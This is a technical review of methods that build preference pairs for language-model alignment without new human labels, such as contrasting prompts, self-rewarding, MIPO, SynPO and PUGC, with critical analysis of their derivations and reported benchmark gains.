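A model that cannot reliably tell a good answer from a mediocre one may still be able to write both on request. Methods that use contrasting prompts rely on this ability. The model answers the same question under two different instructions, and each answer is labelled as better or worse according to the instruction that produced it. Training then pairs these answers with the question alone, which teaches the model to give the better answer without the instruction.

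Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, built preference pairs this way with the early LLaMA models. Just before the assistant's turn, they put a short description of the wanted kind of answer in one prompt and the unwanted kind in the other. They otherwise kept the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the answers would differ in little besides helpfulness or harmlessness. They then trained a preference model on the pairs and used it to guide reinforcement learning.

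In a second version of the method, the model itself judged which of the two answers was better, and its judgement replaced the label from the prompt. When LLaMA-7B wrote the answers, GPT-4 preferred the version with prompt-based labels in 86% of comparisons on requests for help and 89% on story outlines. With LLaMA-30B, those shares fell to 47% and 36%. The smaller model was much better at writing answers that differed as prompted than at judging which was better, but the larger model was not.

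A prompt-based label can still be wrong, because sampling is random and the model may misread the instruction. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, check each pair with the model's own probabilities. For a positive prompt $p_+$, a negative prompt $p_-$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, they compute

$$R = \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid p_-, x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid p_-, x)}$$

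An answer scores well if the positive prompt makes it much more likely than the negative prompt does. On safety questions, the sign of $R$ from Llama 2 7B matched GPT-4's judgement on 77.4% of the pairs that Llama 2 7B had generated, while the same model's written judgements matched on only 55.5%. On answers from other sources, the sign of $R$ matched on 53.8%, little better than chance.

Liu and colleagues subtract a capped multiple of $R$ inside the DPO loss, which requires a wider margin on pairs with a clearer difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model won 30% of comparisons against a model trained without $R$ and lost 17%, with the rest tied. Contrasting the prompts made a larger difference, as the full method won 53% of comparisons and lost 24% against a version that sampled both answers from the same prompt.

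### Why small models make poor graders

Self-rewarding, in which the model scores its own answers, was first tried on a 70-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues tried the same grading prompt on Mistral-7B, for answers to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. About 80% of the answers received the same score, 4 out of 5.

With scores in such a narrow range, many prompts have no usable pair. If each answer independently had an 80% chance of scoring 4, all four answers to a prompt would score 4 about $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, so the true share is probably higher. Averaging several scores for each answer breaks ties, but this is only useful if the small differences it produces reflect quality.

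*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) reports the same weakness in other small models. The models scored pairs of answers from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. Llama-3.2-1B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in only 6% of pairs, because it gave most answers a 1. The figure was also 6% for Qwen2.5-3B, because it gave most answers a 5. Qwen's accuracy rises to 100% if ties count as correct, so accuracy measured that way can mean little.

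### Asking for a ten and asking for a three

Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the grading step. Their method, only-prompting self-rewarding, generates two answers to each request by putting a different prefix before it each time. The chosen answer comes from a prompt for a "top-notch" answer that merits 10 out of 10, and the rejected answer comes from a prompt for a "good" answer that merits some lower score. They use regular expressions to remove answers that mention the score, such as those that open by announcing a 10-score answer.

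The model trains on these pairs with the SimPO loss, then writes new ones for the next round, for three rounds in all. The lower score rises each round, so the rejected answers become harder to distinguish from the chosen ones. The sequence is 3, 5 and 9 in the description of the method, but 3, 5 and 7 in the ablation table and a figure.

The two prefixes differ in their adjectives as well as their scores, and "top-notch" is stronger praise than "good". Yang and colleagues had advised keeping the two wordings close to avoid teaching the model irrelevant differences. The adjective might account for part of the contrast, and the experiments do not separate its effect from the score's.

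### What the Bayes argument proves

Xu and colleagues support the method with a short proof. Let $f(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r$ be the requested score. They assume that quality is bounded and that the scores given to an answer cluster around its true quality:

$$p(r \mid x,y) \propto e^{-\gamma\,(f(x,y)-r)^2}$$

A larger $\gamma$ means that scores follow quality more closely. Bayes' theorem then describes how a model should answer when asked for a score of $r$:

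$$\pi(y \mid x,r) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{-\gamma\,(f(x,y)-r)^2}$$

The request makes answers with quality near $r$ more likely. Xu and colleagues consider an objective that rewards quality close to the maximum and penalises distance from the reference model. They show that asking for the top score gives the best possible value of this objective, and that asking for any lower score gives a worse value.

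This falls slightly short of what the method needs. The objective includes the distance penalty, so a better value does not by itself mean better answers. With the squared form above, however, a stronger result follows in one step. The squared terms in $f$ cancel when one divides the distribution for a score of 10 by the distribution for a lower score $s$:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x, 10)}{\pi(y \mid x, s)} \propto e^{\,2\gamma(10-s)\,f(x,y)}$$

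The ratio rises steadily with quality, so the chosen answers must be better on average whenever the model's possible answers differ in quality at all. The formula from Pan and colleagues for the policy that DPO learns then gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,\frac{2\gamma(10-s)}{\beta}\,f(x,y)}$$

In this ideal case, training on the pairs has the same effect as reinforcement learning with the true quality as the reward. SimPO's loss has a different optimum, so the formula is only a rough guide to the actual runs.

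The bound on quality is harmless, but the link between scores and quality is a strong assumption. In the theory, a score measures an existing answer, whereas the prefix only requests an answer with that score. The model may associate "10 out of 10" with length, confidence or elaborate formatting rather than accuracy and usefulness, in which case $f$ represents those qualities instead. The answers that included their own score are a small example of the prefix producing something unintended.

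To test the link, Xu and colleagues scored the answers with Starling-RM-7B, a public reward model. Its average score rose with the requested score, which supports the direction of the effect. Even with a rising average, a large share of the pairs can be labelled wrongly when the two requested scores are close.

As an invented example, suppose the model can give answers of quality 3, 6 and 9 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and let $\gamma = 0.05$. A request for quality 10 then gives an average quality of 7.1.

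| Score requested for the rejected answer | Average quality of rejected answers | Pairs with the better answer marked as rejected, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8 | 8% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 15% |
| 7 | 6.1 | 27% |
| 9 | 6.8 | 42% |

At $s=9$, the labels are only a little better than coin flips, so the discrepancy between the two published sequences matters for replicating the experiment. The exponent in the formula for the learned policy also shrinks with $10-s$, so a narrower gap weakens the signal in theory. Any benefit has to come from something the theory leaves out, such as the difficulty of learning from pairs that the model already separates easily.

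### How much the prompts add after SimPO

Both of Xu and colleagues' models had already been trained on preference pairs with SimPO's loss before the first round. The base Mistral-7B, after SFT, was trained on UltraFeedback pairs ranked by GPT-4, and Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on its own answers, ranked by PairRM. Xu and colleagues copied their SimPO scores, so the models' scores at the start of the prompted rounds are inferred. For the instruct model, the table lists the original SimPO scores.

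| Training | Mistral-7B, LC win rate | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B-Instruct, LC win rate | Mistral-7B-Instruct, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or instruct model | 8.4% | 4.8 | 17.1% | 6.2 |
| SimPO on preference pairs | 21.5% | 6.0 | 32.1% | 6.6 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 19.9% | 5.6 | 26.7% | 6.1 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 20.8% | 5.5 | 27.9% | 6.3 |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 19.7% | 5.5 | 27.0% | 6.3 |
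| Only prompts, round 1 | 23.4% | 5.8 | 32.5% | 6.4 |
| Only prompts, round 2 | 24.2% | 6.0 | 33.9% | 6.5 |
| Only prompts, round 3 | 25.9% | 6.0 | 34.5% | 6.4 |

On the instruct model, the LC win rate rose by 17.4 points, 15.0 from SimPO and 2.4 from the three prompted rounds. On the base model, SimPO contributed 13.1 points and the prompted rounds 4.4. The headline 34.5% therefore comes mostly from training on ranked pairs, and is slightly below the 35.1% that a later group obtained with ordinary DPO.

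A different choice of test questions could produce a difference of 2.4 points, and this difference is between a newly measured score and a copied one. The 4.4-point difference on the base model is more convincing, though it also relies on a copied score.

Part of the instruct model's gain probably comes from longer answers. Its raw win rate rose from 37.5% to 42.0% between the first and third rounds, more than twice the rise in its length-controlled rate. On MT-Bench, neither model scored higher than it did after SimPO.

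Two experiments on the base model don't rely on copied scores, because Xu and colleagues ran both sides of the comparison themselves. In one, they tested the starting model with the 10-out-of-10 prefix and without further training. It scored 22.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% after one round of training and 25.9% after three. Its MT-Bench score was only 5.5, because the model added remarks about its own score that the judge marked down. Training on filtered pairs kept the benefit of the prefix and removed the remarks.

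In the other experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the lower score at 3 throughout. The LC win rate was 23.4% after the first round, 22.8% after the second and 23.7% after the third, so the last two rounds added almost nothing. With rising scores, the win rate after the third round was 2.2 points higher. They conclude that the model needs harder rejected answers later in training.

That conclusion rests on one run of each version and a difference of about one and a half standard errors. It also fits poorly with other findings. Pan and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of a wider contrast to higher quality in the chosen answers, and the chosen prefix was the same in both versions. In the work on Temporal Self-Rewarding, keeping the rejected answers weak helped because the contrast between chosen and rejected answers had been shrinking. The rising scores may still have helped here, but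 confirming this would require repeating the comparison with several random seeds.

The comparison with self-rewarding has a different weakness, which is that the starting point of the self-rewarding runs is unclear. If they began with the same SimPO-trained models, self-grading made both models worse, as one would expect from a judge that gives nearly every answer a 4. If they began earlier, the prompted runs had a large head start. In either case, the comparison also needs a run that continues from the SimPO-trained model for three more rounds with PairRM as the ranker, to measure how much worse the prompts do than a trained ranker.

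### Contrasting prompts against annotated pairs

Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Steering Optimization*, come closer to a fair comparison. They trained four models on the UltraFeedback prompts, once with the dataset's annotated pairs and once with pairs from contrasting prompts. To make the contrasting prompts, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a good and a bad instruction for each request, and the model in training answered the request under each instruction. They ran each comparison with both DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The table gives LC win rates.

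| Starting model | Before | DPO, annotated | DPO, contrasting prompts | IPO, annotated | IPO, contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT only | 20.6% | 22.0% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, SFT only | 20.1% | 20.2% | 37.7% | 43.9% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.1% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 32.1% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 19.5% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 30.9% | 27.8% |

Contrasting prompts score far higher than annotation in the DPO columns, probably because the DPO settings suited the annotated pairs badly. Training on those pairs with DPO barely changed the models' scores, but the same pairs took the Llama SFT model to 48.1% with IPO, so the pairs can't be the problem. Xiang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1, whereas the wider search by Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best values for DPO below 0.01.

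With IPO, annotated pairs give higher scores than prompted pairs on three of the four models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, and the average advantage is 1.1 points. This is the best evidence in favour of contrasting prompts, because both kinds of pairs are tested with the same starting model, requests and loss. However, UltraFeedback's answers come from other models, while the prompted answers come from the model being trained, which may compensate for less accurate labels.

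A strong model does not seem necessary for writing the instructions. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote them instead, the DPO result rose from 29.5% to 31.8% on the Llama SFT model and fell from 37.7% to 36.2% on the Qwen SFT model.

Xiang and colleagues' own method is meant to make the rejected answers more natural. A bad instruction often tells the model to ignore the request, which produces text that the model would hardly ever write unprompted. Lowering the probability of such text teaches it little, so they trained a separate copy of the model to write the data. This copy learned to prefer, under the bad instruction, the kind of answer the model gives with no instruction. With IPO, pairs from this copy raised the four scores to 51.4%, 46.2%, 32.4% and 28.4%, which beats the annotated pairs on all but the last. This is some independent support for the idea that rejected answers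 should be plausible, but it is not evidence about raising a score from round to round.

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, produces the better answer by giving the model more information instead of a different target. One model writes both a request and a hint. A second model answers with and without the hint, and the answer with the hint counts as chosen. The first model earns a reward when its hint makes the unaided answer much less likely, which pushes it towards requests that the second model handles poorly. Training excludes pairs on which the hint had a very large effect, because the hint may have contained the answer.

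The method needs no outside prompts, but the gains are small. With a Qwen model as judge, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 24.1% to 23.9% after one round and 27.9% after two. The rate for Qwen3-8B-Base went from 8.9% to 9.1% and then 8.5%.

### A rejected answer from the wrong prompt

All these methods need someone to describe a good answer, if only as "10 out of 10". Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), a method by Nam and colleagues, removes this requirement. The chosen answer is the model's ordinary answer to the prompt, and the rejected answer is its ordinary answer to a different prompt. For a request to explain random variables, the chosen answer might be an explanation of random variables and the rejected one a recipe for soup.

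It is not obvious what a model could learn from such an easy comparison. Suppose someone sees a prompt $x$ and two answers in unknown order, one written for $x$ and one written for a random prompt. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ averaged over all prompts. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that $y_1$ is the answer written for $x$ is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} = \sigma\big(i(x,y_1) - i(x,y_2)\big)$$

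where

$$i(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The quantity $i(x,y)$ is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the answer. It measures how much more likely the answer is given this prompt than given an average prompt. Its average over all prompts and their answers is the mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

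The DPO loss treats the difference between two implicit rewards as a prediction of exactly this kind, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2))$. Such a loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the implicit reward must therefore equal $i(x,y)$, up to a constant for each prompt. Since $\hat r_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the trained policy is

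$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is also the policy that maximises the average of $i(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Nam and colleagues derive it differently, by showing that the DPO loss on these pairs is the same as InfoNCE with a single negative example. InfoNCE is a loss from representation learning that gives a lower bound on mutual information.

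Suppose two answers to a prompt each have a probability of 0.1. The first is specific, and its average probability across prompts is 0.001. The second is a stock reply that would fit many requests, and its average is 0.02. Dividing each answer's probability by its average gives ratios of 100 and 5. With $\beta = 1$, the specific answer is 20 times as likely as the stock one at the optimum. A smaller $\beta$ would favour the specific answer much more strongly.

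The reward is computed with the frozen starting model, so training the policy doesn't change how a given response is scored. Nam and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the changing policy's mutual information as the reward, which did worse than MIPO in most settings. On the Community Alignment personalisation data, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 78.0% to 80.2%, while MIPO raised the score to 93.7%.

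### Where MIPO helps

The main use is personalisation, where the prompt combines a request with a description of the user, such as a seventh grader or someone with a doctorate in mathematics. The chosen answer responds to the request and description together, while the rejected answer responds to the same request with another user's description or none. By the same derivation, training then rewards answers that are more likely given this user's description and the request than given the request alone.

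The closest earlier method is SAMI, from *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024), which uses its own loss to tie answers to written principles. Nam and colleagues adapted SAMI to personalisation as a baseline for MIPO, which keeps the ordinary DPO loss. SAMI doesn't always work with a model's own data. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) first had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write its own training answers, then switched to answers from the stronger instruct version.

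The table shows average scores on three personalisation datasets and, separately, on four tests of maths and multiple-choice science. Personalisation scores are win rates against answers that people had preferred or that GPT-4o had written, with ties counted in the model's favour. Maths and science scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Personalisation, prompt only | Personalisation, SAMI | Personalisation, MIPO | Maths and science, before | Maths and science, MIPO |
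|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 37.7 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 74.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

All five are instruct models, and the "prompt only" column already includes the user's description. Nam and colleagues report relative gains of 3% to 16% on personalisation, apart from 51% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 1% to 20% on maths and science. The 20% gain is a rise of 7.5 points from a low starting score, and the largest Qwen model gained only half a point.

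The personalisation figures are also raised by selection, because they use the best source of rejected answers for each dataset. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on one benchmark, rejected answers generated without the user's description gave 74.6%, those generated with another user's description gave 56.0%, and chosen answers reused from other prompts gave 40.9%, barely above the 39.3% from prompting alone. Someone without a labelled test set would have to choose a source in advance. The derivation supports the first two, because they change the description and keep the request the same.

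The judges are another weak point. They were larger models from the same family as the model being tested, and one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, scored the answer people had preferred strictly higher than the other in only 63% of Community Alignment pairs. The gain was smaller but more trustworthy in a test on Llama-3.3-70B that used four stronger judges from OpenAI and Google. Forced to pick one of two answers, these judges chose MIPO's over the one from prompting alone in 54% to 62% of cases.

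In the maths experiments, the rejected answers were the chosen answers to other prompts, so ordinary SFT on exactly the same text serves as a control. SFT lowered Llama-3.2-1B's average from 37.7% to 35.5%, while MIPO raised it to 45.3%, so the improvement must come from the contrast. The rejected text also has to be something the model might write. On one personalisation benchmark, using random strings of characters as the rejected text left Llama-3.2-1B at its starting score of 79.8%, while using answers written for other users raised it to 89.7%.

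### What a wrong prompt cannot teach

The derivation also sets a limit on what MIPO can improve. Suppose there are $N$ equally common prompts, and an answer has some chance of appearing under prompt $x$ but none under any other. Its average probability is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/N$, so

$$i(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/N} = \log N$$

Every such answer earns the same reward, whether it is right or wrong. A correct solution to a sum and a solution with an error in the last line both contain the numbers in the question, and neither would appear in reply to any other prompt. MIPO therefore doesn't train the model to prefer the correct one. It also can't supply a missing fact. Nor can it reward qualities that good answers to all prompts share, such as clarity, because these are as common in the rejected answers as in the chosen ones.

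MIPO may raise maths scores by making a small model less likely to wander from the question or fall back on stock phrases, as small models sometimes do. On multiple-choice questions, it may also correct a habit of choosing one letter too often. If a model picks B for 50% of all questions and C for 15%, but gives B a 40% chance and C a 35% chance on this question, the ratio of the chance on this question to the overall rate is 0.8 for B and 2.3 for C. Training then shifts probability from B to C. These explanations fit the large gains for the weakest model and the almost complete lack of gains for the strongest, but no experiment tests them directly.

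Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what the model can already do and needs varied prompts. If all the prompts are alike, an answer to one is nearly as likely under the others, so the reward is close to zero.

### Labels behind the prompts

Neither case needs a new ranking once the prompted training begins, but both rely on earlier judgements.

| | Only prompts (Xu and colleagues) | MIPO (Nam and colleagues) |
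|---|---|---|
| New annotated pairs | None in the three prompted rounds | None |
| Starting model | SimPO on GPT-4's rankings (Mistral-7B) or PairRM's (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | Llama and Qwen instruct models |
| Reward model or filter | Regular expressions | None |
| Seed examples | Two hand-written prefixes | Eight worked examples in the prompts for the maths tests |
| Choice of prompts | UltraFeedback's | Requests with user descriptions from GPT-4o, or questions from maths and science datasets |

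Xu and colleagues chose the SimPO stage deliberately. They found that their method produced larger gains on a model that had already been trained on preference pairs, and suggest that such a model captures human preferences better. If so, the prefix elicits a preference that the model learned from the annotated pairs. The method is better described as a way to continue preference training without new rankings than as a replacement for preference training.

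In MIPO's personalisation tests, human preferences also enter through the prompts. Two of the three datasets record which answers people chose but not why. GPT-4o read the chosen and rejected answers and wrote a description of what each user seemed to want, and these descriptions became part of the training prompts. The comparison with prompting alone is still fair because every method received the same descriptions. MIPO used no such descriptions and no correct answers for the maths and science questions, so the only preference labels involved there were those used earlier to train the instruct models.

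## Pairs made by revising the answer: SynPO

A model can also create a preference pair by improving a draft. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that revising an answer is easier than writing a good one from scratch. Its method, synthetic preference optimisation (SynPO), trains a model to write new prompts and to revise its own answers to them. The model learns both skills from a seed set of 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo.

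SynPO started from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B after SFT on public dialogues, as in the base-model experiments by Meng and colleagues. These models were not yet fully trained for chat, and their length-controlled (LC) win rates were only 6.6% and 5.4%.

### How SynPO makes a pair

The prompt generator learns to reproduce a seed prompt and its answer from three keywords. A program picks two of them from the seed prompt and the third, the noise keyword, from an unrelated prompt. If the seed prompt asks how to prune a lemon tree in winter, for instance, the keywords might be "lemon tree", "winter" and "mortgage", and the model has to learn to ignore "mortgage". When it writes new prompts, it receives three keywords from a paragraph of web text, and these may not fit together well either. In a preliminary test, adding the noise keyword raised GPT-4 Turbo's average rating of the prompts from 7.92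 to 8.99 out of 10 without making them less varied.

SynPO also trains a new response improver in each round. The current model drafts answers to the seed prompts, and the improver, a copy of the starting model, learns to turn these drafts into GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Training includes only examples where a scoring model rates GPT-4 Turbo's answer clearly higher than the draft. Otherwise, the improver could learn to make good drafts worse.

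The current model then drafts an answer to each new prompt, and the improver revises it. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi_{t-1}$ the model from the previous round and $R_t$ the improver. For a new prompt $x$, the draft $d$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ are

$$d \sim \pi_{t-1}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y_w \sim R_t(\cdot \mid x, d), \qquad y_l \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

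The rejected answer comes from the starting model, and the draft is left out of the pair. This keeps the difference between the chosen and rejected answers large as the chosen answers improve, which also helped in Temporal Self-Rewarding.

The same scoring model filters the pairs, keeping those in which the chosen answer scores clearly higher. Each round adds 10,000 pairs to a pool, so the fourth round trains on 40,000. Every round restarts training from $\pi_0$ with the SimPO loss, so the rejected answers are on-policy when training begins.

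### Four rounds against annotated pairs

Dong and colleagues compared SynPO with three other sources of pairs, using the same starting models and loss. One source was the annotated pairs in UltraFeedback, for which they used models that Meng and colleagues had already trained. The other two were self-rewarding and "sampling and ranking", in which the scoring model picks the best and worst of five answers. Both used model-written prompts and the same number of pairs as SynPO.

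| Training | Mistral-7B, LC win rate | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, LC win rate | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.6% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| UltraFeedback's annotated pairs | 21.5% | 16.8% | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Sampling and ranking, round 4 | 11.6% | 9.6% | 14.2% | 10.4% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 26.1% | 21.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| SynPO, round 1 | 13.3% | 9.8% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
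| SynPO, round 2 | 25.7% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 24.6% |
| SynPO, round 3 | 31.7% | 24.1% | 28.6% | 32.5% |
| SynPO, round 4 | 34.0% | 22.8% | 32.1% | 31.4% |

After four rounds, SynPO scores higher than training on annotated pairs, by 12.5 LC points on Mistral and 10.1 on Llama. These gaps are far larger than the choice of test questions could explain. On Arena-Hard the lead is smaller, and both models did best in the third round.

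The LC win rates for the annotated pairs are identical to those Meng and colleagues published, but the starting models score one or two points lower than they reported. The annotated-pair results may therefore come from an evaluation that gives slightly higher scores, in which case SynPO's true lead is a little larger.

SynPO had no such lead on MT-Bench, where it averaged 6.71 on Mistral and 7.24 on Llama over both turns, compared with 6.78 and 7.15 for the annotated pairs. Both methods scored about a point higher than the starting models. Llama's second-turn score rose from 5.36 to 7.04 with SynPO, so training on single requests did not harm its follow-up answers.

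On six general tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, SynPO raised Mistral's average from 58.2% to 61.4% and Llama's from 63.3% to 68.3%. Training on annotated pairs gave 60.9% and 66.0%. Most of SynPO's gain came from one test, TruthfulQA, where Mistral's score rose by 16 points and Llama's by 18. UltraFeedback includes TruthfulQA among its sources, so some test questions may have been among the seeds. Dong and colleagues found almost no overlap when they searched for shared runs of 13 words, but this search can miss short questions.

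On the maths benchmark GSM8K, Mistral's score fell from 34.7% to 31.1%, with a low of 25.3% in the third round, while Llama's rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues suspect that the scoring models caused the difference, because the small PairRM filtered Mistral's pairs and the stronger ArmoRM filtered Llama's.

### How much of the gain comes from GPT-4 Turbo

SynPO used 18,000 answers from the model that serves as both judge and baseline on AlpacaEval 2, so part of its gain could come from imitating that model. Dong and colleagues tested simpler uses of the same answers on Llama-3-8B.

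| Training on the seed examples | LC win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.4% |
| Preference training, GPT-4 Turbo's answer over the starting model's | 11.6% |
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 20.1% |
| SFT, then preference training, GPT-4 Turbo's answer over the fine-tuned model's | 24.6% |
| SynPO, round 4 | 32.1% |

SFT on the seed answers alone gives 14.7 of SynPO's 26.7 points of improvement. Adding one stage of preference training on the same answers brings this to 19.2 points, or 72% of the total. The remaining 7.5 points come from the new prompts and revised answers, but GPT-4 Turbo still influenced these, since the improver learned to revise by imitating it.

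The seed answers also explain much of the gap between the two self-generated baselines. Self-rewarding started with the same 18,000 answers, plus about 16,000 grading examples from GPT-4 Turbo. On Llama, its first round scored 20.1%, the same as SFT on the seed answers. Sampling and ranking apparently had no such answers to learn from, which makes it a weak baseline for SynPO. SynPO's lead of 7 to 8 LC points over self-rewarding is a better measure of what its procedure adds.

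SynPO may not need repeated rounds. In a separate test of the prompts, a single round with 20,000 prompts took Llama to 24.3%. In the main experiment, Llama scored 10.6% after the first round, with 10,000 pairs, and 23.4% after the second, with 20,000. The improvement between those rounds may come mostly from having more pairs, rather than from a better model writing the drafts. Comparing round 4 with a single round on 40,000 pairs would help test this.

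There is also a theoretical reason to suspect that SynPO is close to imitation. Pan and colleagues analysed DPO with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers sampled from the policy as it trains. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight near one half. The average gradient of the log-likelihood over a model's own samples is zero, so the rejected answers cancel out to a first approximation. What remains is

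$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\right)$$

which is SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Their experiments agree. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached an LC win rate of 37.6% and SFT on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%.

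The result is only a rough guide. SynPO's rejected answers come from the starting model, so they match the policy only at the beginning of training, and it uses the SimPO loss, which differs from DPO's. The direct test would be to run SFT on the improver's answers, but Dong and colleagues did not report this.

Dong and colleagues' results give one reason to use an improver. Preference training reached only 11.6% with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers as chosen, but 24.3% with the improver's answers on a similar number of prompts. They attribute the poor result to a distribution shift, since GPT-4 Turbo's text is very different from what the small model would write. The improver may produce versions of those answers that the model can learn from more easily. However, SFT on the seeds followed by preference training did just as well, at 24.6%.

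It is also unclear how much the improver revises. Its training examples pair a draft with a separately written answer rather than an edited version of the draft. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it learns to paraphrase as well as to improve. If it made no use of the draft, it would do the same job as a model trained with SFT on the seed answers. Comparing the improver with and without the draft would show how much the draft matters.

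Revision without such examples does not seem to help. Lee and colleagues tried Self-Refine, an earlier method that revises answers using written feedback, on training data for Llama-3-8B. DPO on the refined answers gave an LC win rate of 11.8%, compared with 11.9% on the unrefined answers.

### Questions drawn from existing text

SynPO's prompts matter less than its answers. In the single-round test, training on model-written prompts gave 24.3% and training on ordinary UltraFeedback prompts gave 23.8%, a negligible difference. Prompts from Self-Instruct, an older generation method, gave 21.7%. The practical benefit of model-written prompts is that a model can produce as many as training requires.

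Generated prompts usually need a filter, because some are vague or impossible to answer. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) discards a problem with a definite answer if the model's most common answer differs from the answer generated with the problem. For open-ended requests, it generates several candidates, has a reward model score sample answers to each, and keeps the request with the highest score. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye et al., 2025) also uses rewards to guide how prompts are created. With DPO and no extra human prompts, its method raised Gemma-2-9B-it from 51.6% to 60.1% on Arena-Hard.

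*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes PUGC, a method that uses existing text as the source of both a question and a standard for judging the answers. For example, given a post arguing that a cast-iron pan is best for steak, the model writes a reader's question about how to cook steak. It then checks that the post contains enough information to answer the question, and samples several answers without seeing the post.

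A judge model called Prometheus scores each answer, using the original post as the reference. Tan and colleagues average eight scores per answer and train with DPO on the best and worst answers. They break ties by choosing the shortest of the best answers and rejecting the longest of the worst.

With 60,000 texts, PUGC raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's LC win rate from 17.1% to 35.9%, while the average answer grew by only 29 characters. For the baselines, the same judge ranked answers to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts without references. These baselines reached 26.6% with DPO, 20.9% with ORPO and 29.2% with SimPO. On the SFT-only version of Mistral, PUGC's advantage with DPO was much smaller, at 17.6% against the baseline's 15.6%.

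Further tests show where PUGC's 9.4-point gain over the DPO baseline on the instruct model comes from.

| Training data for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with DPO | LC win rate |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts, no reference | 26.6% |
| PUGC prompts, no reference | 31.1% |
| PUGC prompts, original text as reference | 35.9% |
| PUGC prompts, random text as reference | 16.7% |
| PUGC without the check that the text answers the question | 28.9% |

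About half of the gain comes from the new prompts and half from the references. The references add 4.8 points, similar to the gain Shi and colleagues found when they showed DeepSeek-V3's answers to a self-judge. Using a random text as the reference removes the benefit of training, so the judge relies on the reference it is given. On 202 pairs of answers, showing the judge the original text raised its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo from 55.2% to 65.6%, counting ties as half.

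The judge must also be able to use a reference. When Tan and colleagues replaced Prometheus with Skywork, a reward model that scores higher on a standard test of such models, the LC win rate fell to 16.1% with references and 14.8% without.

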